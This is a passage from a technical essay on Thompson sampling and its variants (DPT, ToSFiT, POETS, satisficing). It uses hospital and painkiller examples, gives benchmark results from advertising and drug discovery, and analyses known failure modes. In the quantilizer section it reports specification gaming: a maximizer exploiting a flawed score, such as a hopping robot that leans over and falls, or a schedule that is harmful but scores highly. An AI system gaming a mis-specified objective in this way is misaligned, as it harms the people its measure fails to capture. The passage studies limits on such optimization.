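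A second experiment used bandits with a hidden structure, in which a few unknown numbers determined the average reward of every arm. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which treated the arms as unrelated, collected the example data. DPT still learned from the labels to use the structure. It clearly outperformed this version of Thompson sampling and nearly matched a specialized algorithm that was given the structure in advance.

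The Dark Room task is a 10 × 10 grid with an invisible goal, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 goal positions and tested it on the other 20. Given records of random wandering with an average return of 1.1, it averaged 61.5. When it had to explore on its own, it reached a higher final return than RL², a network trained by reinforcement learning to adapt to new tasks.

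Lee and colleagues also proved that DPT and posterior sampling produce the same behaviour with the same probabilities under certain assumptions. One is that the network fits its training distribution perfectly. Another, which they call compliance, is that the actions in the example data depend only on what was visible at the time, not on hidden knowledge of the task. Compliance rules out the error with the boxes. If experts had chosen some of the example actions, the network would learn that frequently chosen actions tend to be good, and would then treat its own frequent choices as evidence that those actions are good. In a test with such data, the trained network did behave differently from posterior sampling, favouring actions with a reliable record over uncertain ones.

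For tasks with several steps, the theorem requires a small change to the training. The network must also see the states it has visited so far in the episode and the actions it took there, presented as optimal actions. This resembles self-delusion, but it is useful here because it has the same effect as drawing one hypothesis and keeping it. In the corridor example, if the first step happens to go left, the network treats left as the optimal action and keeps going left. After the episode, the steps go into the ordinary data as a record of what happened, no longer presented as optimal. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) likewise describes the network as implicitly carrying out the steps of posterior sampling.

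In DPT, the objective enters only through the labels. For bandits, Lee and colleagues generated the tasks themselves, so they knew which arm had the highest average reward and could use it as the label. When they assumed that no optimal policy was available for Dark Room, they ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1,000 episodes on each training task and used its actions as labels, with about the same results. Reward was thus maximized in advance, and the predictor learned to predict the resulting actions. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as one case of a broader scheme in which a network learns to predict the actions of an "expert algorithm", so the choice of expert also determines the goal.

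### Filling in the outcomes that nobody has seen

Labels of this kind are often unavailable. A news site that wants to know which of today's articles will engage readers most has no list of right answers, but it has records of how readers responded to earlier articles. It can train a predictor on these records without specifying a best action.

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, trained such a predictor and used it for Thompson sampling. They treat each day's problem as a table with a row for every article and a column for every reader. Each entry is the response the reader would give to the article. Showing an article to a reader reveals one entry, and the rest stay missing. They trained the predictor only to forecast the next entry in a row from the article's text and the row's earlier entries.

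To choose an article, the program has the predictor generate the missing entries one at a time, feeding each invented response back in before generating the next. It then averages the rewards in each row, as if the whole table were real, and shows the next reader the article with the highest average. After the real response arrives, the program discards the invented entries and starts again.

Arm B shows why this works. One of its two patients has recovered, so the next recovers with probability 2/4. An invented recovery raises the following patient's probability to 3/5, and an invented failure lowers it to 2/5. Because early invented results shift later ones in this way, one imaginary future might settle at a cure rate of 70% and another at 35%. Over many repetitions, these long-run rates follow the Beta(2, 2) distribution, the posterior for arm B. Inventing only one patient per arm, the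 common mistake, leaves too much random noise. A long series averages that noise away, leaving only the uncertainty about the rate.

Cai and colleagues proved a regret bound showing that the method does as well as a Thompson sampler that makes perfect use of the text, up to an error that depends on how far the predictor's loss exceeds the minimum. Better prediction on old data therefore gives a better guarantee for decisions, even though training the predictor involves no decisions. In simulations based on a news recommendation dataset, using the article text reduced the exploration needed.

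The objective in this system is a fixed function that converts each response into a reward, and the maximization is a comparison of row averages. Both are outside the trained network and take only a few lines of code. The predictor itself has no objective. If the site rewarded reading time instead of clicks, it could keep the same predictor without retraining, provided the forecasts covered reading time.

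### When there are too many candidates to compare

A program can easily compare row averages for a few dozen articles, but it cannot do this for proteins, because there are about 10¹³⁰ sequences of 100 amino acids. Even if it drew a complete hypothesis about which sequences are stable, it could not check them all to find the best.

Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2026), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, avoid the search by training a language model to produce each candidate with the probability that it is the best one. Generating a sequence then replaces both drawing a hypothesis and maximizing under it. Their method, ToSFiT, starts from a pre-trained model, which already tends to write plausible proteins, and repeats the following steps:

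1. The language model generates a candidate, and a test measures its reward.
2. A separate statistical model, a Gaussian process, uses all the results so far to estimate the reward μ of any candidate and the uncertainty σ of that estimate.
3. A small update to the language model's weights raises the average of μ + σ√(−2 ln π), where π is the probability that the language model gives to the candidate.

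The second term keeps the model exploring. A candidate with π = 0.5 gets a bonus of about 1.2σ, and one with π = 0.01 gets about 3σ. Rare candidates therefore become more likely if their reward is very uncertain, and the bonus disappears once tests have removed that uncertainty. The distribution that maximizes this average closely approximates probability matching.

Menet and colleagues compared ToSFiT with seven other methods on three tasks, each with 25 random seeds. The tasks were writing a help-page answer close to a hidden reference text, designing heat-stable proteins, and designing quantum circuits that produce low-energy states. ToSFiT made the best use of a limited number of evaluations. One of the other methods trained the language model to maximize the estimated reward without the bonus for uncertainty. It found worse candidates, and its outputs were at high risk of losing their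 variety.

The starting model also mattered a great deal. Leaving the number of qubits out of the prompt made the circuits much worse, and large weight updates brought quick early gains but then erased useful knowledge from pre-training. The regret bound reflects this because it is the usual rate for Thompson sampling plus a penalty for the gap between the language model and the ideal distribution.

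ToSFiT's objective comes from the measured rewards, which influence the language model through the Gaussian process. The weight updates carry out the maximization gradually. On its own, the trained model is an ordinary text generator with no reward function and no search, but its most probable outputs are the ones most likely to be best, given the evidence.

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, remove the separate reward model as well. They rely on a known result about language models trained to earn reward while staying close to a reference model. In such a model, the probabilities themselves encode a reward:

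r(a) = β × [ln π(a) − ln π_ref(a)] + constant,

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference probabilities π_ref. If training makes one answer ten times as likely and leaves another unchanged, the model implicitly values the first one more by 2.3β.

POETS trains 16 versions of a model that share almost all their weights and differ only in a small addition to the last layer. Each version's training counts every measured result a random number of times, often zero, one or two. The versions therefore learn different implicit rewards, and their disagreement approximates posterior uncertainty. To generate a candidate, the program picks one version at random and samples from it. In one test on mathematics problems, using 16 versions added only 7.7% to the running time.

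The objective enters through the training loss, which fits the differences between implicit rewards to the differences between measured rewards. If all candidates earned the same reward, the loss would push every version back to the reference model. POETS with a single version is equivalent to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. In this case, at least, posterior sampling extends reward maximization by adding an estimate of uncertainty to the same training signal.

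Menet and colleagues also compared POETS with evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates the best candidates found so far. The version of POETS in the table reuses recent results in training.

| Average best reward found | Protein, 500 evaluations | Protein, 4,000 | Circuit, 500 evaluations | Circuit, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POETS | 70.4 | 92.1 | 10.45 | 11.39 |
| Evolutionary search using an 8-billion-parameter language model | −3.9 | 26.9 | 10.95 | 11.17 |
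| Evolutionary search without a language model | 7.6 | 72.3 | 10.10 | 12.58 |

On proteins, POETS used a specialized model with 0.7 billion parameters and was far ahead early on, but evolutionary search with a 284-billion-parameter model had overtaken it by 4,000 evaluations, reaching 95.8. On circuits, the simple search without a language model won comfortably in the long run, though it relied on mutation rules written specifically for circuits. The regret theorem applies to an exact form of Thompson sampling that POETS only approximates, so its guarantee does not cover POETS itself.

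## Which part does the optimizing, and how strong it becomes

DPT, the news site's program and ToSFiT each maximize in a different place. A smaller example shows how removing each part of Thompson sampling in turn affects a hospital's patients. Suppose the hospital has three drugs and two theories about them, which it considers equally likely.

| Cure rate | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
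| If the A-theory is true | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| If the B-theory is true | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 55% | 55% | 60% |

Thompson sampling draws a theory for each patient, then gives drug A if it drew the A-theory and drug B if it drew the B-theory. It never gives drug C, because C is not the best drug under either theory.

The first patient therefore has a 55% chance of recovery, compared with 60% on drug C. But the result is evidence about which theory is true. If the patient took A and recovered, the probability of the A-theory rises from 50% to 73%. If the patient took A and did not recover, it falls to 22%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the second patient's chance of recovery is 58% and the third's is 61%. After five patients, the hospital can expect to have cured more people in total than if it had given everyone C. In the long run it finds out which theory is true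 and cures 80% or 70% of patients, an average of 75%.

### Removing one part at a time

Besides the sampler, this procedure has an objective (what counts as a good outcome), a selection step (the rule that turns beliefs into an action) and feedback (adding results to the data). A hospital that kept only the sampler would have a program that prints "A-theory" half the time and "B-theory" the other half, and no patient would get any treatment.

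The table gives the average chance of recovery when the hospital removes or replaces one part at a time.

| How the hospital chooses | First patient | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 55% | 75% |
| Thompson sampling without updating | 55% | 55% |
| Draw a theory, then pick drugs in proportion to their cure rates | 57% | 62% |
| Thompson sampling with the aim of curing as few patients as possible | 55% | 35% |
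| Pick drugs at random | 57% | 57% |
| Average the theories, then pick the best drug | 60% | 60% |
| Average the theories, but treat one patient in ten at random | 60% | 73% |
| Pick the best drug under the more probable theory | 55% | 75% |

Without feedback, the probabilities stay at 50–50 and the hospital keeps curing 55% of patients. Choosing a drug at random would be slightly better, because it would sometimes pick drug C. However, good data collected beforehand can replace feedback. If past trials had already given the A-theory a probability of 99%, drawing a theory from that fixed posterior for each patient would cure about 79% of them.

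Knowledge can't make up for a weak selection step in the same way. Suppose the hospital knows which theory is true but gives each drug in proportion to its cure rate. Under the A-theory, it gives A to only 44% of patients and cures 64% of all patients. Under the B-theory, it cures 59%. More data can't raise the 62% average, because the hospital keeps prescribing drugs it knows are worse.

Changing the objective reverses the result. With the same theories, random draws and updates, a hospital that wanted to cure as few patients as possible would end up giving everyone the worst drug, which cures 40% under the A-theory and 30% under the B-theory.

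Replacing the sampler has more mixed effects. If the hospital instead averages over the theories, it chooses drug C, which cures 60% of patients whichever theory is true. C's results therefore never favour one theory over the other, and the hospital stays at 60%. A single forced test of another drug may not change this. If the first patient on A recovers and the second does not, the A-theory's probability is 43%, drug C again has the highest average cure rate, and the hospital stops learning which theory is true.

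But other kinds of exploration also work. Choosing the treatment at random for one patient in ten brings the long-run recovery rate to 73%. This is two points below the 75% maximum because the random choices continue after the hospital has learned everything it needs. Always following the more probable theory reaches 75% with no random draws, except to break the tie at the start. It also learns faster than Thompson sampling here. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the second patient's chance of recovery is 63%, compared with 58% under Thompson sampling.

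That last result depends on A and B both being informative. In the earlier example with a familiar drug and a new one, following the more probable theory would have ended the experiment. Russo and colleagues show the same danger in 10,000 simulated runs with three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The greedy algorithm does not always end up on the best arm. For example, if the worst arm succeeds on its first two tries, the algorithm keeps choosing it, because its estimate settles near 0.7 while the untried arms stay at 0.5.

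A reply in the comments on *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* similarly separates Thompson sampling into two maximizations, an inner one that finds the best action within each hypothesis and an outer one that sets the probabilities of the actions across hypotheses. Keeping only the inner one gives plurality, the rule in the last row of the table. Because of the inner maximization, neither plurality nor Thompson sampling ever picks a compromise like drug C.

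The sampler therefore contributes well-targeted exploration that fades when it is no longer useful. The objective, the selection step and the data determine where that exploration leads and how much reward the hospital eventually gets.

### Decisions from one or a few samples

When there is nothing to learn, acting on a single theory leads to somewhat worse decisions, and Vul, Goodman and colleagues calculated how much worse in *One and Done?* (2014). They wanted to explain why people's answers often match an ideal Bayesian calculation on average, even though each person seems to consider only one or two possibilities. For example, when asked how long a cake will bake if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, people give answers that vary about as much as random draws from the correct posterior.

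In their simplest case there are two actions, and exactly one is correct. The better-supported action is correct with probability p. An agent that uses the full posterior always takes it, so it is right with probability p. An agent that draws k samples takes the action that most of them favour. If q is the chance that the majority favours the better-supported action, this agent is right with probability

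qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

With one sample, q equals p. At p = 0.75, the agent is right 62.5% of the time instead of 75%, which is the largest gap for any p. The gap shrinks as p approaches 0.5, where even a perfect calculation hardly helps, and as p approaches 1, where almost any sample gives the right answer.

If all values of p from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, random guessing is right 50% of the time, one sample 67%, three samples 70%, five samples 71% and the full posterior 75%. So the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement. Vul and colleagues add that drawing samples takes time that the agent could use to make more decisions. If a mistake loses as much as a correct answer gains, one sample per decision is best unless acting takes roughly ten times as long as drawing a sample. The conclusion is similar with up to 32 options, although the best number of samples rises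 faster as sampling takes less time.

They also checked whether people draw more samples when more is at stake. Using data from 25 published experiments, they estimated how strongly participants favoured the more likely option, with the same kind of exponent as in Scott's range of rules between Thompson sampling and plurality. An exponent of 1 corresponds to one sample, and higher exponents to more. The implied number of samples rose with the money at stake (correlation 0.61).

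These figures assume that every mistake is equally bad. A single sample can earn reward with little computation and still be likely to miss a rare danger. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 1%, predicts that an action will kill the patient. A single draw misses that theory 99% of the time, and it takes 69 draws to have an even chance of including it. Vul and colleagues cite a statistics textbook according to which 100 samples are often enough for ordinary purposes, but 2,500 or more may be necessary to avoid discounting rare events.

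Taking more samples also changes how much an agent explores. If the hospital with three drugs draws two theories per patient and averages them, half the time it will draw one of each and prescribe C. This raises the first patient's chance of recovery from 55% to 57.5%. With a hundred draws, the hospital would prescribe C almost every time and learn almost nothing, so its long-run results would be worse even though each decision, judged alone, would be better.

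The number of samples an agent stores has a different effect from the number it uses per decision. Russo and colleagues tested a version of Thompson sampling that trains several neural networks on slightly different data and picks one at random for each decision. With 100 possible actions, 30 networks were enough for very good performance. Smaller collections made the agent greedier, which can help in a short run but makes it more likely to settle too early on a bad action, because it can never sample a plausible theory that none of its networks represents.

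### How far the choices move from the base

The three-drug hospital gains at most 20 points over always using drug C. To see how strong the selection can become, suppose a hospital chooses among 1,000 dosing schedules for a painkiller, and doctors left to themselves would use each one equally often. Those equal frequencies are the base distribution, and a decision rule's strength is how far it moves the choices away from them.

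This can be measured in bits. A rule that makes a schedule twice as likely as the doctors do has moved it by one bit, and a rule that makes it ten times as likely has moved it by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The average number of bits over the rule's own choices is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rule's distribution from the doctors'.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that limits this movement. She worried that the stated objective rarely covers everything people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Her rule, the quantilizer, ranks the actions by the stated objective, then draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With 1,000 schedules and q = 0.1, it picks one of the top 100, each with probability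 1%. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states formally that no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Thompson sampling has no such limit. If every schedule is equally likely at the start to be the best, it first chooses among them exactly as the doctors do, and the divergence is zero. After that, the divergence is log₂ 1,000 − H, where H is the posterior entropy of the best schedule in bits, so each bit of uncertainty the hospital removes about which schedule is best adds one bit of selection. Thompson sampling passes the quantilizer's 3.3 bits when the hospital is about as unsure as if 100 schedules were still equally likely, and it approaches 10 bits as evidence accumulates.

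Suppose the program measures only pain relief after one week. The schedule that scores highest leads to addiction, a harm of 1,000 units per patient, and the other 999 schedules are harmless. In the rows for Thompson sampling, the harmful schedule is the leading candidate and the others share the remaining probability equally.

| Rule | Chance of the harmful schedule | Divergence from the base | Average harm per patient |
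|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' habit | 0.1% | 0 bits | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 3.3 bits | 10 |
| Thompson sampling, at the start | 0.1% | 0 bits | 1 |
| Thompson sampling, leader 50% likely to be best | 50% | 4.0 bits | 500 |
| Thompson sampling, leader 99% likely to be best | 99% | 9.8 bits | 990 |
| Thompson sampling, in the limit | 100% | 10.0 bits | 1,000 |

More evidence makes this worse, because the program never observes addiction and every new result confirms that the harmful schedule relieves pain. A low-regret guarantee then means that the program will find the harmful schedule and keep using it.

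In the row with 4.0 bits, Thompson sampling is only slightly stronger than the quantilizer by average divergence, yet it does 50 times as much harm because it concentrates half of its choices on one schedule. A low average divergence does not prevent such harm. The quantilizer's protection comes from its cap on every action.

In some cases, the cap also reduces the reward only slightly. If the schedules' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the doctors average 0.5, the quantilizer averages about 0.95 and the best schedule scores 1. Going from the quantilizer to the best schedule takes another 6.7 bits of selection, which adds only about 0.05 to the score and here multiplies the harm by 100.

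The posterior does not determine which of these rules the hospital uses. The hospital could rank the schedules by their posterior average and use a quantilizer to choose from the ranking. New data would then improve the ranking, but no schedule would become more than ten times as likely as it was before selection. The same posterior can therefore lead to 3.3 bits of selection or 10, depending on the rule.

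Carey explains when the cap helps. Suppose true performance is the measured score plus a hidden part that is never positive and that lowers performance by at most k on average under the base. A quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average measured score minus k/q. In the painkiller example, k is 1 and k/q is 10. The guarantee fails if the hidden part can be positive without limit, because large hidden gains on some actions can then offset arbitrarily large hidden losses on others in the base's average.

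Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score depended on how far it leaned. Agents that maximized the flawed scores did badly at all three intended tasks, and in the hopping task the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from recordings of human play, did better than the maximizers on every task. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

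A quantilizer's cap also weakens if it applies separately to each step of a long task. If a disaster requires one particular series of ten actions, and the cap lets each action become ten times as likely as under the base distribution, the whole series could become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Carey avoids this by treating a whole way of playing an episode as one action.

### Settling for good enough

Another way to reduce the pressure is to aim for less reward. Drug C shows why Thompson sampling can seem too demanding, and the suitcase lock from the discussion of Garrabrant's essay is a more extreme case. The right six-digit combination earns 10 points, a wrong one earns 1, and passing earns 9. Thompson sampling would make about 500,000 wrong guesses on average before it opened the lock, each earning 8 points less than passing. It would then need another four million rounds to catch up with someone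 who had always passed.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, proposed satisficing as a remedy, using the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best one. In their opening example, each of a huge number of arms pays a fixed reward, and the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling keeps trying new arms, because under any theory it draws, some untried arm is better than all those it has tried. Stopping at the first arm that pays at least 0.95 would be far better, and takes about 20 tries on average.

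Satisficing Thompson sampling keeps the posterior and changes the target. With many independent arms, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw an average reward for each arm tried so far from its posterior.
2. Look for the first of these arms whose drawn reward is within a tolerance D of the best possible.
3. Take that arm if there is one, and otherwise try a new arm.

The method still matches probabilities, but it takes each action with the probability that that action is the first good-enough one. Setting D to zero gives ordinary Thompson sampling.

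If each round counts 1% less than the one before, ordinary Thompson sampling has a total discounted regret of 50 in the example with infinitely many arms. The satisficing version, with a suitable tolerance, has at most 10. Russo and Van Roy also simulated an advertising problem with 400 adverts and only 50 rounds, and found that the average reward per round was 1.21 with satisficing and 0.67 with ordinary Thompson sampling.

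Their theorem explains the improvement with an information argument like the one for ordinary Thompson sampling. If α is the weight of each round relative to the one before, the total discounted shortfall below a standard set D under the best reward is at most

√(Γ × I / (1 − α²)).

Γ measures the average regret incurred to gain information, similar to the information ratio, and I is the amount of information needed to identify the good-enough action. If a fraction δ of all arms is good enough, I is at most 1 + ln(1/δ) nats. For δ = 0.05, this bound is 4.0 nats, or 5.8 bits, however many arms there are. Finding the best of a million equally promising arms takes 20 bits.

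The three drugs show the same trade-off. Identifying the best drug takes one bit, because the hospital has to know which theory is true. Accepting an average shortfall of 15 points takes no information, because drug C already achieves it. Rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to study how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of quality, describes this trade-off in general. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) describes a successor to the satisficing method that recalculates, in every round, the adequate target that requires the least information.

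Satisficing therefore limits the search. This matters for safety when the search itself is dangerous, because an agent that has found a satisfactory action has less reason to try the others. But the limit on information does not cap the probability of any action.

Suppose the painkiller scores are again spread evenly, the tolerance is 0.1, and the hospital goes through the schedules in random order. Satisficing Thompson sampling eventually settles on one of the top 100, each equally likely. The average harm is 10 per patient, the same as for the quantilizer. But while the quantilizer harms one patient in 100, satisficing Thompson sampling has a 1% chance of settling on the harmful schedule, in which case every later patient gets it.

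Even this depends on the order and on how many schedules are good enough. With a tolerance of 20 points, drug C is good enough under both theories in the three-drug hospital. If the hospital takes the first good-enough drug on a fixed list that starts with C, it always prescribes C. If the list runs A, B, C, it prescribes A under the A-theory and B under the B-theory, exactly as Thompson sampling does, even though the tolerance would also allow C.

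A flawed measure can also remove the slack completely. If the addictive schedule scores 1 and no other schedule scores above 0.8, this harmful schedule is the only one within 0.1 of the best score. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that, in its own test problem, satisficing becomes equivalent to optimization when only the best arm passes the threshold. A safety argument most needs to address this case, because exploits of a badly written objective often score far above ordinary behaviour. The quantilizer would still give the harmful schedule to only 1% of patients.

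Researchers measure satisficing with satisficing regret, which counts only the shortfall below a threshold. This measure also leaves room for strong optimization because it doesn't penalize performance above the threshold. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) analyses a simple algorithm whose total satisficing regret stays below a constant however long it runs, under certain assumptions about how the rewards change. The algorithm chooses arms at random until some arm's average reaches the threshold, then picks the arm with the highest average as long as at least one arm meets the threshold.

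Aiming for a satisfactory solution may even help an agent find the best one. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a neural-network agent that uses rate-distortion theory to adjust its target. The agent could settle for satisfactory behaviour, but it also found optimal solutions more efficiently than its non-satisficing counterpart.

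## Measured performance and known failures

Researchers have also tested Thompson sampling on commercial and scientific data, where the assumptions of the regret theorems hold only roughly. Chapelle and Li began their 2011 experiments at Yahoo with simulated bandits of 10 or 100 arms. The best arm succeeded half the time, and the others succeeded 2 or 10 percentage points less often. Thompson sampling's regret grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate and stayed below that of a UCB algorithm.

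They then simulated delayed feedback. A program chose among ten items for a million rounds, with one chance in 1,000 each round that a new item would replace an old one. When results arrived at once, the regret was 9,105 for Thompson sampling and 24,145 for UCB. When results arrived only every 1,000 rounds, it was 59,256 for Thompson sampling and 226,220 for UCB. UCB repeats the same choice until new results arrive, so a bad choice lasts for the whole wait, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices over several items.

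The advertising test used real page visits and 66,373 real adverts, but simulated clicks. The program chose adverts for about 13,000 visits an hour and updated its model of click rates at the end of each hour.

| How the program chose adverts | Regret |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling with the posterior's spread halved | 3.72% |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 3.81% |
| UCB, best of three settings | 4.14% |
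| Best-looking advert, with occasional random choices, best of three settings | 4.98% |
| Always the best-looking advert | 5.00% |
| Random choice | 31.95% |

Thompson sampling performed best, but always choosing the advert with the highest estimated click rate achieved 95% of its improvement over random choice. Most of the gain in this test therefore came from maximizing over a good estimate, and drawing from the posterior added a little more. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing stream of visitors provided some exploration even when the algorithm did not deliberately explore.

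"An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling" compared methods for choosing news articles using real clicks from 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had shown each visitor a random article. Replaying these records gave an estimate of how many clicks each method would have earned. Thompson sampling was competitive throughout, and significantly better than the other methods when feedback arrived an hour late.

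### Searching chemical libraries

Drug researchers now use Thompson sampling on a much larger scale. Chemical suppliers list billions of molecules that they have never made but could make to order by joining standard building blocks. Scoring them all on a computer takes too long.

*Thompson Sampling—An Efficient Method for Searching Ultralarge Synthesis on Demand Databases* (Klarich, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps a distribution of scores for each building block instead of each molecule. The program draws a score for every block, joins the blocks with the best draws, scores the resulting molecule and updates the distributions for those blocks. In one test, the score came from docking, a calculation of how well a molecule fits a protein. The program found more than half of the top 100 molecules in a library of 335 million after scoring 1% of the library. A random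 1% would contain one of the top 100 on average.

This works because molecules that share a block tend to have related scores. *Exploration of structure-activity relationships for the SARS-CoV-2 macrodomain from shape-based fragment linking* describes a search of more than 22 billion molecules that chemists could make from 960,398 building blocks using 143 reactions. The program had to learn only about the blocks. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) extends the approach to several properties at once and compares the method's choices with an exhaustive screen of 94 million candidates.

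A compound that scores well in a search may not work as a drug. *A Machine Learning-Enhanced Ligand-Based Workflow Identifies Novel Cryptosporidium parvum Inhibitors* (Huber, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests of compounds from one search, which looked for compounds that act against a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Thompson sampling searched 51 million compounds within minutes on four processor cores, and further filters reduced its selection to a short list. Of the 21 compounds tested from this search, seven were active (33%), compared with 13 of 48 (27%) in an earlier campaign without Thompson sampling. With so few compounds, that difference could easily be chance.

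The program also used similarity to a known drug candidate as a stand-in for its real objective. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the search towards familiar types of molecule. The most potent compound came from the earlier campaign.

In *High-throughput screening of catalytically active inclusion bodies using laboratory automation*, Thompson sampling was used to choose which enzyme variants to test in the laboratory, in batches of 48. The experiments stopped once one variant had more than a 95% probability of being the best.

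### Small errors in the posterior

The advertising program approximated its posterior by giving each weight in its model a separate bell curve, ignoring any correlations between the weights. This seems to have done little harm, since the program's 95% confidence intervals contained the true click rate 95.1% of the time.

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proved that a small error in the approximate posterior can still break the regret guarantee. Suppose again that arm A cures 60% of patients and arm B cures 50%. The paper's first construction takes the exact posterior and moves a little probability from hypotheses in which A is better to those in which B is better. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the exact posterior from this approximation can be as large as ε, the sampler may choose A with probability at most e^(−ε), however much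 data it has. It then loses at least 0.1 × (1 − e^(−ε)) recoveries per patient.

| Error ε | Recoveries lost over 10,000 patients | Over 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | At least 95 | At least 9,516 |
| 0.01 | At least 10 | At least 995 |
| 0.001 | At least 1 | At least 100 |
| None (Lai–Robbins benchmark) | About 45 | About 68 |

Any constant error of this kind makes regret grow in proportion to the number of patients. But the rate of loss falls with the error, so a sampler ten times as accurate loses about a tenth as much. Phan and colleagues stress that another approximation with the same ε can do better. Their theorem shows only that a bound on ε does not guarantee low regret.

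The second construction explores too little. Suppose the exact posterior gives a 10% probability that the hospital's new drug is better than the familiar one, and the approximation leaves that possibility out. Variational inference, a common fast method, measures the error in the reverse direction, from the approximation to the posterior, which gives only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. But the hospital now never prescribes the new drug, so it gets no evidence about it and the error never shrinks. Bengio worries about this danger of missing hypotheses.

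Occasional random choices fix this second failure. If the hospital picks a drug at random with probability 1/t for patient t, it makes only about ten random choices in the first 10,000 patients, but it never stops making them. The exact posterior then concentrates on the better drug, and an approximation with a bounded reverse error must do the same. Phan and colleagues proved that regret per round then falls to zero even if the allowed error is a large constant. In their simulations, random choices helped the samplers that explored too little but did not help one that explored too much.

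*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) also starts from the finding that bounding one such measure of error is not enough. The other approach is to make the error shrink as data come in.

*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) proves that approximate sampling can achieve logarithmic regret, as exact sampling does. Its sampler takes many small steps through the space of hypotheses, each moving towards higher posterior probability with some random noise added. As an arm collects n results, the width of its posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a fixed sampling error would eventually exceed the remaining uncertainty. Starting each round from the previous round's sample keeps the error small enough with a constant number of steps per round. The proof assumes that rewards and priors have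 smooth distributions with a single peak, and a posterior over theories of the world would be unlikely to meet such conditions.

### Priors that are wrong and confident

A better sampler does not correct a bad prior, because even an exact posterior is calculated from that prior. A bad prior often does little harm, though. In a simulation by Chapelle and Li, the best arm succeeded 10% of the time and the others 8%, and Thompson sampling beat UCB despite using a flat prior.

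Mazumdar and colleagues' bound on how far the posterior is from the truth includes the logarithm of the ratio of the prior's highest value to its value at the truth. When the ratio is 1,000, the logarithm is only about 6.9. If the prior rules out the truth, the ratio is infinite, so the bound gives no limit.

But this bound applies to an arm that already has results, and a confident prior can prevent a program from getting any. Suppose the familiar drug cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 80%, but the hospital expects the new one to cure only 20%. If that belief carries the weight of results from ten patients, the prior is Beta(2, 8). A draw for the new drug then exceeds 50% about once in 51 patients, so the program soon tries it. If the belief carries the weight of results from 100 patients, the prior is Beta(20, 80), and such a draw comes about once in 4.5 billion patients.

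Jaiswal and colleagues count each new result at less than full weight, which makes the prior's influence last longer. In their experiments, this helped when the prior was informative and did limited harm when the prior was wrong. It also made very large losses less common when the main danger was settling on an arm slightly worse than the best.

Chapelle and Li tried narrowing the posterior. This often lowered average regret in runs of moderate length, but in some runs regret became very large.

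### Choices made of many parts

A prior can be far too confident without appearing so. Zhang and Combes (2021), in *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions*, studied problems in which each action combines many uncertain parts. Suppose a driver chooses every day between two routes with 20 sections each. The reward is the number of sections without a delay, and the driver sees which sections of the chosen route had delays. The good route never has delays, so it scores 20. Each section of the other route has a delay on 10% of days, so that route scores 18 on average. Thompson sampling starts with a flat prior over each section's chance of delay.

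Half the time, the program tries the worse route first. As it collects data there, the total of its draws for that route approaches 18, averaging about 16.7 after ten days and 17.5 after 30. For the untried route, it adds up 20 random numbers between 0 and 1. That total averages 10, and the chance that it reaches 18 is about 4 in 10 trillion. Unless the program switches in the first few days, it will practically never find the better route. Nearly half of all runs get stuck this way.

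A forced trial of the good route hardly helps, since even 20 successes out of 20 raise the average draw for that route only to 13.3. Zhang and Combes proved that no fixed number of forced trials prevents the problem in general, because the number needed depends on the unknown gap between the routes. They also proved that the regret can grow exponentially with the number of parts, and that in some problems Thompson sampling does worse than choosing by coin toss for any realistic number of rounds. In simulations with 14 parts per option, more than a tenth of runs took at least 50,000 rounds to try the best option once.

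This is consistent with the guarantees on Bayesian regret. A flat prior for each section implies a strong belief about the total, which lies between 7 and 13 with a probability of about 98%. A route that scores 18 or 20 is practically impossible under this prior, so Bayesian regret gives such problems almost no weight.

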